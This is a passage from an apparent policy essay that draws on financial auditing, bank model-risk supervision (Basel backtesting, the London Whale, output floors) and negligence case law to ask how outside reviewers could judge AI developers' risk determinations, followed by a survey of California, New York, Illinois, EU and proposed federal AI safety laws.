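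By the summer the committee had "backed away" from the framework, according to *CFO*. Its final report, in August 2008, asked the SEC and PCAOB only to publish statements on how they evaluate judgments. "There is no safe harbor," Michael Cook, who led the group that wrote the recommendation, said in *Compliance Week*. The committee also softened a separate proposal on materiality. It had wanted guidance that a large error can sometimes be immaterial, just as a small one can be material, but investors feared that managers would use this to excuse too many mistakes (Posner 2008, *SEC posts Final Report of Advisory Committee on Improvements to Financial Reporting*). The SEC received the final report weeks before the worst of the financial crisis and does not appear to have issued the statement on judgments.

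The committee was probably right to give up on a safe harbor, which would have rewarded companies for the volume of their documentation. The weaker statement it settled for would still be useful in AI. METR has not said how much weight it gives a developer's own judgment, and it could do so without promising to defer.

### What carries over to AI

An AI reviewer who reports a range instead of a verdict shows readers how much the evidence settles. In the dispute over Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold, for example, a range would have been more informative than "not yet." But auditors' habit of accepting any figure inside the range would be dangerous when the decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 2.0, the developer's estimate is 1.8, and the reviewer considers anything from 1.6 to 2.3 reasonable. An auditor would accept 1.8, but the developer has to decide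 whether the uplift is above or below 2.0, and the range includes values on both sides. A reviewer who accepted the estimate would let the developer say "below" whenever the evidence was unclear. It would be better to ask how much of the range lies above 2.0 and what would happen if the true figure were there.

Materiality also needs adjusting. To an accountant, an error of a given size matters about as much wherever it occurs in a set of accounts. But when an estimate is compared with a threshold of, say, 2, the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 changes the decision, while the difference between 1.2 and 1.4 hardly matters.

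Auditors' practice of looking for bias across many judgments also suits reviews of AI risk. In a single uplift trial, the developer chooses which participants to exclude, how long participants can work and how to score partial answers. If a developer makes eight debatable choices without bias, and each is independent and equally likely to raise or lower the measured risk, the chance that all eight lower it is 1 in 256. To see such a pattern, a reviewer has to know about the choices and the alternatives the developer rejected. The reviewer should also compare determinations on successive models, as auditors compare estimates from year to year.

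Errors about dangerous models mostly can't offset each other the way errors in accounts can. A bank that overestimates its losses from lawsuits and underestimates its losses from loans may still report the right profit. But if a developer releases a model it should have held back, needlessly holding back another does not undo the harm. If five "below" determinations each have a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one is wrong. A reviewer who found each determination reasonable might therefore still have good reason to worry about all five together.

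Reviewers of AI developers could adopt auditors' tests for assumptions almost unchanged. They could ask a developer which assumptions its conclusion depends on, such as how much tacit knowledge a weapon-maker needs, and whether the conclusion would still hold if those assumptions changed. They could also check whether claims made in different parts of the company are consistent. A developer that told investors its models had transformed its research, but told safety reviewers that the effect was modest, would have to explain the difference.

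The agreed rules are harder to replace in AI review. An auditor judges whether an estimate is reasonable against accounting rules that the company did not write. Those rules define what the company should measure, though they leave room for judgment about the amount. An AI developer writes its own capability thresholds, so a reviewer has much less to hold it to than an auditor does.

Auditors can also compare loan-loss estimates with outcomes, because loans are eventually repaid or not. ISA 540 requires them to review how earlier estimates turned out so that they can decide where to look harder now. The review is not meant to condemn judgments that were sound at the time. If a bank estimated loan losses of 100 for three years in a row and then lost 118, 121 and 115, its auditor would have good reason to distrust a fourth estimate of 100. Estimates of catastrophic risk can rarely be tested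 this way. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely if the annual risk were 1 in 1,000 and 90% likely if it were 1 in 100, so a decade without one would provide little evidence about which estimate was right.

Developers make smaller predictions that reviewers can check fairly soon, such as how long a filter will withstand expert attackers or how well the next model will do on a virology test. A reviewer who compared these predictions with the results would learn whether a developer tends to be too optimistic, though a company that predicts test scores well may still be wrong about catastrophes.

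## How banks and their supervisors challenge internal risk models

Every working day, banks compare their models' forecasts of trading losses with the actual results, and a bank whose model does badly must hold more capital. No other reviewers of expert judgment get such quick and regular evidence about whether the judgment was right.

Capital is the funding a bank gets from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set the minimum at 8% of risk-weighted assets (RWA), a total in which riskier assets count for more. A bank can calculate its RWA using the regulators' standard formulas or, with permission, its own models. The Basel Committee is a group of supervisors whose standards member countries turn into law. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gave two reasons for allowing banks' own models: they can track actual risks more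 closely than a formula, and the financial system could become less stable if every bank measured risk in the same way.

Permission to use internal models also tempts banks to understate their risks. Suppose a bank with risk-weighted assets (RWA) of €100 billion adopts a new model that lowers the figure to €90 billion. Its assets and risks haven't changed, but it needs €800 million less capital, which it can lend or pay out to shareholders. AI developers face a similar temptation at a capability threshold.

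### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Its main principle was "effective challenge," meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives if they are separate from the people who build the model and if their pay doesn't discourage criticism. They need the technical skill to find flaws and enough authority, standing and support from senior managers to get them fixed.

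The regulators didn't think a bank could rely on complaints from a model's users. Traders who object when a model overstates the risk of their positions seldom object when it understates that risk.

### The London Whale

In late 2011 JPMorgan Chase told its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA). The office's London traders held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts, and estimated that selling enough of them could cost as much as $516 million. The head of credit trading proposed to cut RWA by about $7 billion through changes to models and only $2 billion through changes to what the office owned, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter from Senator Carl Levin to bank regulators.

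One of these models calculated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. With a 95% VaR of $100 million, the bank should lose more than $100 million on about one day in 20. In January 2012 the portfolio's VaR put both the office and the whole bank over their limits for four days. The office rushed a new model into use, and VaR fell by half the day the model took effect. JPMorgan's internal reviewers approved the model with questions still open, and the bank did not get the required approval from the OCC, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The traders could now buy more without exceeding the limits. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In May the bank found that the new model relied on manual data entry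 and contained formula errors, and it went back to the old one.

The argument for replacing the old model was better than it looks in hindsight. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the new one, told investigators that losses should have exceeded the old model's VaR on at least five days in 100, but had not done so once in the previous year. If the model had been accurate and the days independent, the chance of that in 250 trading days would have been

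0.95²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000003

The old model had therefore almost certainly overstated the risk during that year. But the portfolio was changing fast, and results from a calm year are a poor guide to losses in a volatile one. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7, had warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good conditions. In February, another of the bank's models estimated losses of $6.3 billion over a year of severe stress. A senior risk manager dismissed it as "garbage," but the estimate turned out to be almost exactly right.

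The OCC then examined how JPMorgan reviewed its models. The bank was using 40 VaR models that its own review group had rejected. It had used another model for several years without approval because the developers never gave the group the documents it had asked for, and the group didn't take the matter to senior management. The OCC concluded that the group could not provide effective challenge and lacked stature within the firm. The group's competence was also imperfect, but its lack of influence was the bigger problem, because the bank put several models into use even after the group had correctly identified significant flaws in them.

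By this standard, METR's reviews of Anthropic do well on competence and fairly well on incentives. METR also has some influence, since Anthropic corrected parts of its first sabotage report in response to METR's comments. But METR can't make Anthropic change a risk determination, so a bank supervisor in 2011 would probably not have accepted its reviews alone as effective challenge.

The traders also chose flattering prices for their derivatives. They had normally valued each one near the middle of the range of prices on offer, but in early 2012 they moved toward the favorable end, which reduced their reported losses by about $500 million. The bank's controller checked the prices and accepted nearly all of them because they were within the range. JPMorgan corrected its accounts only after investigators heard recorded calls in which the traders mocked their own figures. A reviewer who accepts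 any estimate within a reasonable range can miss this kind of bias. The calls exposed it by revealing the traders' motives, but reviewers can't count on finding such evidence. When Hagan emailed colleagues a plan to sort trades in whatever way gave the lowest capital charge, one of them advised him to "not put these things in email."

### What replaced SR 11-7

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, which it defines as critical analysis by "objective experts" who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. They must have expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to effect change. These are the three original requirements, slightly reworded.

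The guidance has much less force. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also lets a bank use a model before validating it if the bank has an urgent business need, which JPMorgan's traders could have claimed for their four-day breach. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use.

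The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the agencies plan to ask for public input on how banks should manage AI models. Effective challenge still describes well what an AI reviewer needs, but US bank regulators don't currently apply it to generative AI or AI agents, or strictly enforce it for anything else.

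### How a bank gets permission and loses it

Supervisors have firmer powers over the models that determine a bank's capital. The details vary by country, but the process for trading risk goes roughly like this:

1. The bank applies and submits a report comparing the model's forecasts with a year of actual results.
2. The bank's own validators and the supervisor examine the model's design, data and performance.
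3. The supervisor refuses permission or grants it, often on condition that the bank fixes certain problems by a deadline.
4. The bank keeps comparing forecasts with results and explains every day on which the model failed. The supervisor monitors the model and investigates it from time to time.
5. If the model does badly, the supervisor raises the capital requirement or withdraws permission, and the bank goes back to the standard formula.

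Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, each trading desk must also qualify separately. One test compares the daily profit or loss from the desk's risk model with the figure based on the bank's main pricing systems. If the correlation between the two falls below 0.70, the desk must use the standard formula. It can return to its model only when the correlation is above 0.80, a second statistical measure has recovered, and the desk's forecasts over the past 12 months have been good enough.

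Two smaller rules would suit AI reviews well. Under the first, if a bank can't produce its VaR or its profit figure for a day, that day counts as a failure of the model, so the bank gains nothing by losing records. The second is close to the opposite of the deference that courts give to experts. If a bank has set a number in certain models by judgment instead of estimating it from data, it must explain how it chose the number and why it couldn't estimate it, and show that the choice doesn't understate the risk. Even then, the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* generally treats a risk that depends on such numbers as unsuitable for modeling, and the bank calculates a separate capital charge for it.

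Supervisors can be strict because a bank that may no longer use its internal risk model can switch to the standard formula and keep trading with more capital. A reviewer who rejects an AI developer's determination has no such formula. The nearest equivalent would be a rule that an AI model counts as above the threshold until its developer shows otherwise, which is roughly how Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.

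### The Basel backtest

To backtest a model, a bank compares its past forecasts with what happened. The Basel test uses one-day VaR at 99% confidence over 250 trading days, about a year. A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. An accurate model should produce

250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions

The number will vary by chance, so the committee divides the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (formerly yellow), and ten or more in the red zone. The committee's tables give the probability of each number of exceptions if the days are independent, from which the chance of landing in each zone follows:

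| Share of days the model really covers | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model almost never lands in the red zone, so supervisors can treat ten exceptions as near proof of a problem. A green-zone result is weaker evidence that a model is accurate, because a model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of landing there. The committee considered using a single cutoff, but found none that would rarely reject accurate models and also rarely accept inaccurate ones. In the amber zone, where the model could plausibly be accurate or inaccurate, the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information about the model before taking action. AI reviewers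 could use a middle category for the same reason, especially when an estimate is as close to a threshold as Anthropic's was to a factor of two.

The bank multiplies its model's risk figure by a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92 for five to nine exceptions respectively, and 2.00 for ten or more. The increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is meant to correct the model as well as punish the bank. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that VaR covers only 98% of days. If profits and losses followed a normal distribution, VaR would have to be about 13% higher to cover 99%, which matches the increase in the multiplier.

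However, the multiplier can't make up for a very bad model. If a model's estimate is half the true risk, raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 2.00 still leaves the bank with only two thirds of the capital it should have. The supervisor then needs the power to withdraw permission to use the model.

### Approved models that disagree

In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 17 banks in nine jurisdictions to run their models on the same hypothetical portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million at one bank to €19.7 million at another. Regulators had approved all the models. Setting every bank's supervisory multiplier to the same value did not narrow the range. Most of the variation came from modeling choices that the rules allowed, such as how many years of data to use. When the committee standardized that choice and two others, the differences in value-at-risk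 fell by about a third.

The committee did not try to decide which banks were right, and it considered some variation healthy. It also warned that invented portfolios show only how much results could vary in practice. But a supervisor who approves each reasonable choice separately can end up approving models whose results differ by a factor of three. Nobody has run a similar exercise on AI risk determinations, though it would be fairly easy to give five evaluation teams the same test results and ask each whether the model had crossed the threshold. If the teams split three to two, a reviewer would have reason to put less weight on its own disagreement with a developer.

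The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, carried out a much bigger check between 2016 and 2021, with 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings. It ordered the banks to correct the problems by set deadlines, which raised the RWA from the investigated models by €275 billion, or 12%. At 8%, that increase requires about €22 billion more capital. The banks' main capital ratio fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average. One typical error, according to Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021), was underestimating how much a bank loses when a borrower goes bust.

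If the banks' mistakes had been random, correcting them should have lowered about as many risk figures as it raised. The overall increase of 12% suggests that the models tended to err in the banks' favor, although supervisors probably also looked harder for understated risks than for overstated ones. The ECB still let banks keep using internal models if they fixed the faults. The review shows that approval alone did not ensure the models were sound, and that supervisors could find thousands of problems once they spent years inspecting the banks.

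### The output floor

By 2017 the Basel Committee had decided that better reviews would not solve the problem. The reforms it completed that December restricted internal models in the areas that contributed most to excessive variation (Management Solutions, 2021). They also introduced an output floor which, once fully phased in, prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the amount calculated with the standard formulas.

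Suppose the formulas give a bank risk-weighted assets of €100 billion and its own models give €50 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, so its minimum capital is €5.8 billion instead of €4 billion. If the models give €80 billion, the floor has no effect. A bank already at the floor gains nothing by pushing its models' figures lower, and its supervisor has less reason to dispute every assumption. But a bank with very safe assets must hold capital as if they were riskier, which may encourage it to buy riskier ones.

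A floor works only if the bank can't influence it. In the 2013 exercise, the committee also tested a floor for complex credit portfolios. This floor depended partly on the banks' own estimates, and its results varied more than those of any model it was supposed to limit.

For AI, a floor could be a set of safeguards that every developer above a certain size must apply to its most capable models, even if its own tests put them below the threshold. Developers could then use their own judgment to add protection, but not to remove the minimum. The trigger would have to be something the developer can't easily adjust, such as the computing power used in training. Although such measures are crude and would burden some harmless models, the standard formulas for banks are also crude.

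### Ten years without a catastrophe

The Basel backtest works because a bank produces 250 results a year and an accurate model should fail on two or three of them. An AI developer's most important estimates concern events that may never happen. Ten years without a catastrophe, which are 90% likely at an annual risk of 1%, are still more likely than not at 5%. If each year is independent, the chance is

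0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would put the chance of the lower one at only 60% after ten quiet years. The evidence would favor the lower rate by 20 to 1 only after about 73 quiet years. The same two rates appear in the table of zones, because a model that covers 99% of days fails on 1% of them and one that covers 95% fails on 5%. One year is usually enough to tell the rates apart for a bank's model, because a year gives the bank 250 observations and the developer only one.

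Pooling the experience of several developers helps a little. If five developers each had an annual risk of 1%, there would be a 61% chance that all five had ten quiet years. At an annual risk of 5%, the chance would be 8%. But this assumes that their risks are equal, independent and constant. Developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so the quiet years would mostly be evidence about models that nobody uses any more.

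Banks also have risk models that are hard to check against outcomes. One model in the 2013 exercise estimates losses from defaults and credit downgrades at 99.9% confidence over a year. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed its estimate about once in 1,000 years, so supervisors cannot backtest it directly. The 2011 guidance acknowledged that banks sometimes lack the data to validate a model. It recommended telling senior managers about the limitation and then adjusting the results, restricting the model's use, or relying on other models.

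### What developers could be tested on

The 2026 guidance recommends evaluating the expert judgment built into a model by comparing the model's results with real outcomes. An AI reviewer could do this with a developer's forecasts of test results. Before testing a new model on 50 dangerous-capability tests, the developer would set a limit for each test that it was 95% sure the model's score would not exceed. It would expect 2.5 exceptions, or scores above the limit, just as a bank does. If its confidence was justified and the results were independent, it would have about a 10% chance of five or more exceptions. If its limits held only 80% of the time, the chance would be 98%, so one round of tests would usually reveal overconfidence that serious.

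In practice the results would not be independent, because a model that does unexpectedly well on one virology test will probably do so on others. Fifty related tests might provide no more evidence than ten independent ones. The reviewer should therefore choose tests from different fields and combine the results for several models. It should also hold the forecasts itself, so that the developer can't revise them after seeing the scores.

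Developers could also forecast how often things will go wrong in ordinary use, such as how many times a month users will get past a filter or an AI agent will take an unauthorized action. These events are common enough to count, but a developer counts only the ones it notices, so a poor monitor will make its record look better than it is. Banks don't have this problem with large trading losses, which they can hardly overlook. A reviewer could correct for missed incidents by secretly staging some. If it stages 200 and the monitor catches 150, the monitor finds about 75% of them, so 30 genuine detections would suggest about 40 real incidents. The correction will be too small if real incidents are harder to spot than staged ones. Following the Basel rule on missing data, the reviewer should also count against the developer any day when the monitor wasn't running.

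## Judging reasonableness when no standard of care exists

Reviewers can judge an AI developer's risk determination reasonable only by comparing it with something, but AI risk assessment has few settled methods and no benchmark like the one bank supervisors use. Bank regulators have set how often losses may exceed a model's forecasts, so supervisors can check whether the model is accurate.

Courts face this problem in negligence cases. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm by doing so. Whether the defendant fell short depends on the standard of care, the level of caution that the law or a profession expects in a given activity. A jury can use textbooks and the testimony of other surgeons to judge a surgeon, but it would have much less guidance in judging a developer that ruled out a biological weapons risk.

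### What twelve developers have promised

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published the closest thing to a survey of the field, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scores 60% and 0% on two equally important criteria and another scores 0% and 60%, each averages 30%, but the ceiling is 60%.

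| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The scores depend on demanding criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Stelling and colleagues call these criteria "aspirational" and chose them because the public may expect AI companies to offer similar assurance. But aviation developed its methods over decades of accidents, and AI developers have no comparable history to learn from. A score of 18% therefore shows how far the frameworks are from mature practice elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the companies are negligent.

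The study also covers only what companies have written down. A developer could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything, and a careful developer with a thin document would score badly. This choice of evidence affects the rankings. Meta came out ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

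All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Reviewers can therefore rarely tell from a developer's framework whether the developer took too much risk.

### Industry custom and the tugs without radios

The most obvious way to judge a developer is to compare it with its competitors. In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because their masters had received weather reports. The Hooper and the Montrose had no working radio receivers, but few tug owners supplied receivers.

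In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with radio receivers, even though only one line supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent but is strictly "never [prudence's] measure," because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable receiver cost little and was fairly reliable, and the one line that supplied them showed that the others could have done so.

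If reviewers treated custom as decisive, they would judge a developer with a framework at the 18% median to be reasonable. Under Hand's approach, they would look to the peer ceiling, and especially to cheap precautions that few companies take. Only Anthropic describes in any detail a senior officer responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. Appointing a risk officer costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so the absence of one at other companies is a poor excuse for not doing so. Hand's approach is less useful for the risk determination itself. The peer ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, so there is no proven method that developers are failing to use.

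Custom is also weaker evidence of prudence in AI than it was on the coast. A dozen companies make up nearly all of the industry, they watch one another closely, and some have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor does. Custom is more useful as evidence against a developer. A developer that skipped a test all its competitors run should have to explain why.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

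Hand proposed a more general test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on three quantities, and that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could delay a release for further testing at a cost of $100 million, and the catastrophe it fears would cause $1 trillion of damage. Delay is worthwhile if the probability is above

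$100 million / $1 trillion = 1 in 10,000

At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion, ten times the cost of the delay. At 1 in 100,000, it is $10 million, a tenth of the cost. Competent experts could hold either estimate, and experience won't soon show which is right. They would need about 3,300 releases of equally risky models without a catastrophe to favor a risk of 1 in 10,000 per release over 1 in 1,000 by even 20 to 1.

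The other quantities are uncertain too. The formula should count only the risk that the precaution removes, so if more testing would prevent half of the possible catastrophes, the dividing line doubles to 1 in 5,000. If the delay also costs users $400 million in lost benefits, the line rises to 1 in 1,000. Together, these two reasonable corrections raise the line tenfold, and someone still has to estimate how dangerous the model is.

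The formula still works well for cheap precautions. Suppose a second team could check the test logs for $100,000, and that this would remove only 1% of the risk. The check would be worth doing if the probability of harm were above 1 in 100,000. Experts who disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50,000 can agree on that check. Similarly, nobody needed a precise storm forecast to see that the radios were worth their price.

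A reviewer can also use the formula to work out what probability a decision assumes. A developer that refuses the $100 million delay is acting as if the probability were below 1 in 10,000. The reviewer can then ask what evidence supports a figure that low, which is more productive than arguing about whether the risk is "very low."

### What responsible experts would accept

English courts long judged doctors by the opinions of other doctors. In 1954 John Bolam broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. Staff had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down, and doctors disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice accepted by "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art," even if other doctors would have acted differently.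 The jury found for the hospital.

The *Bolam* test has some appeal for AI because it allows for honest disagreement. Experts who disagree about how much tacit laboratory knowledge matters will read the same virology score differently, and a developer could defend either reading. But many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Under *Bolam*, a developer might need only a few respected colleagues elsewhere in the industry to say they would have made the same decision.

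The House of Lords limited the test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when he had trouble breathing. She said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the expert witnesses disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords ruled for the health authority, but they held that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that is "not capable of withstanding logical analysis," and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits.

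The Lords expected judges to do this rarely, but they cited a case in which a court had done so. Solicitors acting for mortgage lenders in Hong Kong normally handed over the loan before they received the security documents, trusting the borrower's solicitor to send them. One borrower's solicitor disappeared with the money. The court found the lender's solicitors negligent despite the custom, because they could easily have avoided the risk.

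*Bolitho* works much like hard-look review. A reviewer applying it would identify the gap METR found in Anthropic's argument about automated research, no matter how many experts endorsed it. *Bolitho* would not help resolve the dispute over tacit knowledge, because both positions are logical.

Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, and her obstetrician didn't tell her. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court declined to apply *Bolam* to this omission, because how much risk a patient should run is not purely a medical question. Similarly, how much danger a developer may impose on other people is not purely a technical question. The parallel isn't exact, because a developer, unlike a doctor, can't ask everyone who might be harmed.

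### The developer's own promises

A developer has little basis for calling a standard unfair if it wrote the standard itself. US courts generally let a jury consider a company's breach of its own safety rules as evidence of negligence, but not as proof. Treating a breach as proof would give companies good reason to write weaker rules.

Suppose one developer promises four weeks of expert attacks on its safeguards and completes three, while another promises "appropriate testing" and completes one week. A reviewer who judged each developer by its own promise would fail the first and pass the second, although the first did three times as much testing. Many real promises resemble the second. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major decisions, including whether to pause development. They also found that some commitments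 had weakened over time without a clear justification.

Reviewers could reduce this problem by borrowing the contract law rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. They could also hold a developer to the framework in force when testing began, so that it can't relax a promise after seeing the results. Even then, published promises would set only a minimum, which would be low for a developer that promised little.

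### What current law judges

Despite these weaknesses, US state laws rely mainly on developers' own promises. Unlike the White House accord, the laws carry penalties. They and the main alternatives differ in what they allow someone to judge:

| Law or draft | The risk decision itself | Adherence to the developer's framework | Truth of its statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes |
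| New York's RAISE Act, first version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois law | Only indirectly | Yes, with a yearly audit | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly | Yes | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Federal discussion draft | Yes | Yes | Yes, if knowingly false |

**California.** California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest requirements on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, including setting capability thresholds and reviewing whether its safeguards are adequate. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should lie or how much protection is enough. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within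 30 days.

Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty for violating the framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, while the delay in the earlier example would have cost $100 million.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were "reasonable under the circumstances." This exception could lead courts to review some of the developer's risk decision. If a developer announces that its model is safely below a threshold while its own staff put the chance of exceeding it near 50%, a court would have to examine the evidence to decide whether the statement was reasonable. But a developer that openly accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe has said nothing false, so the court would not consider whether that risk was acceptable.

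SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch." An earlier Assembly committee analysis describes a draft with annual outside audits starting in 2030. Those audits, which the final law omits, would still have measured companies against their own protocols.

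The legislators did declare in SB 53's findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but nobody can enforce the findings directly. An injured person could still sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact. The court would then have to choose among the same imperfect comparisons.

According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide what made a risk unreasonable.

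According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the act was not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced it. The new version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach and drops the ban on unreasonable risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement about due care almost word for word. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, and the department, which is used to supervising banks, might use that power to demand more specific frameworks.

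On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied," explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

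The audit covers a whole section of the act, including the ban on false statements and the duty to follow the framework. Taken literally, that scope would sometimes require an auditor to decide whether a developer's claims about risk were reasonable. Most auditors will probably prefer to check compliance with the framework line by line. The act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but those standards were written for financial accounts and include no method for judging a virology test.

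The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, justify that choice, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. Their model evaluations must be at least "state-of-the-art," so they can't defend a poor test just by showing that their competitors use the same one.

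The developer still chooses the acceptable level of risk, but the EU's AI Office receives the framework and can question the justification. California's attorney general has no clear power to question it. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code, but the act still applies to it.

The boldest proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would require large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers, who would judge both whether a developer follows its framework and whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifiers would use their own professional judgment, and the draft contains no instruction to defer to the developer's. They could lose their licenses if models they had verified proved to be inadequately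 protected.

The draft defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles Hand's formula but can be much more lenient. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so it passes. Suppose also that a $100 million precaution would halve the risk. Hand's formula would require the precaution, since it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, but the draft's definition would not.

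The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would bar the release of an advanced model until its developer had taken part in a federal testing program. The bill sets no maximum level of risk for release.

### Whether to fix a standard now

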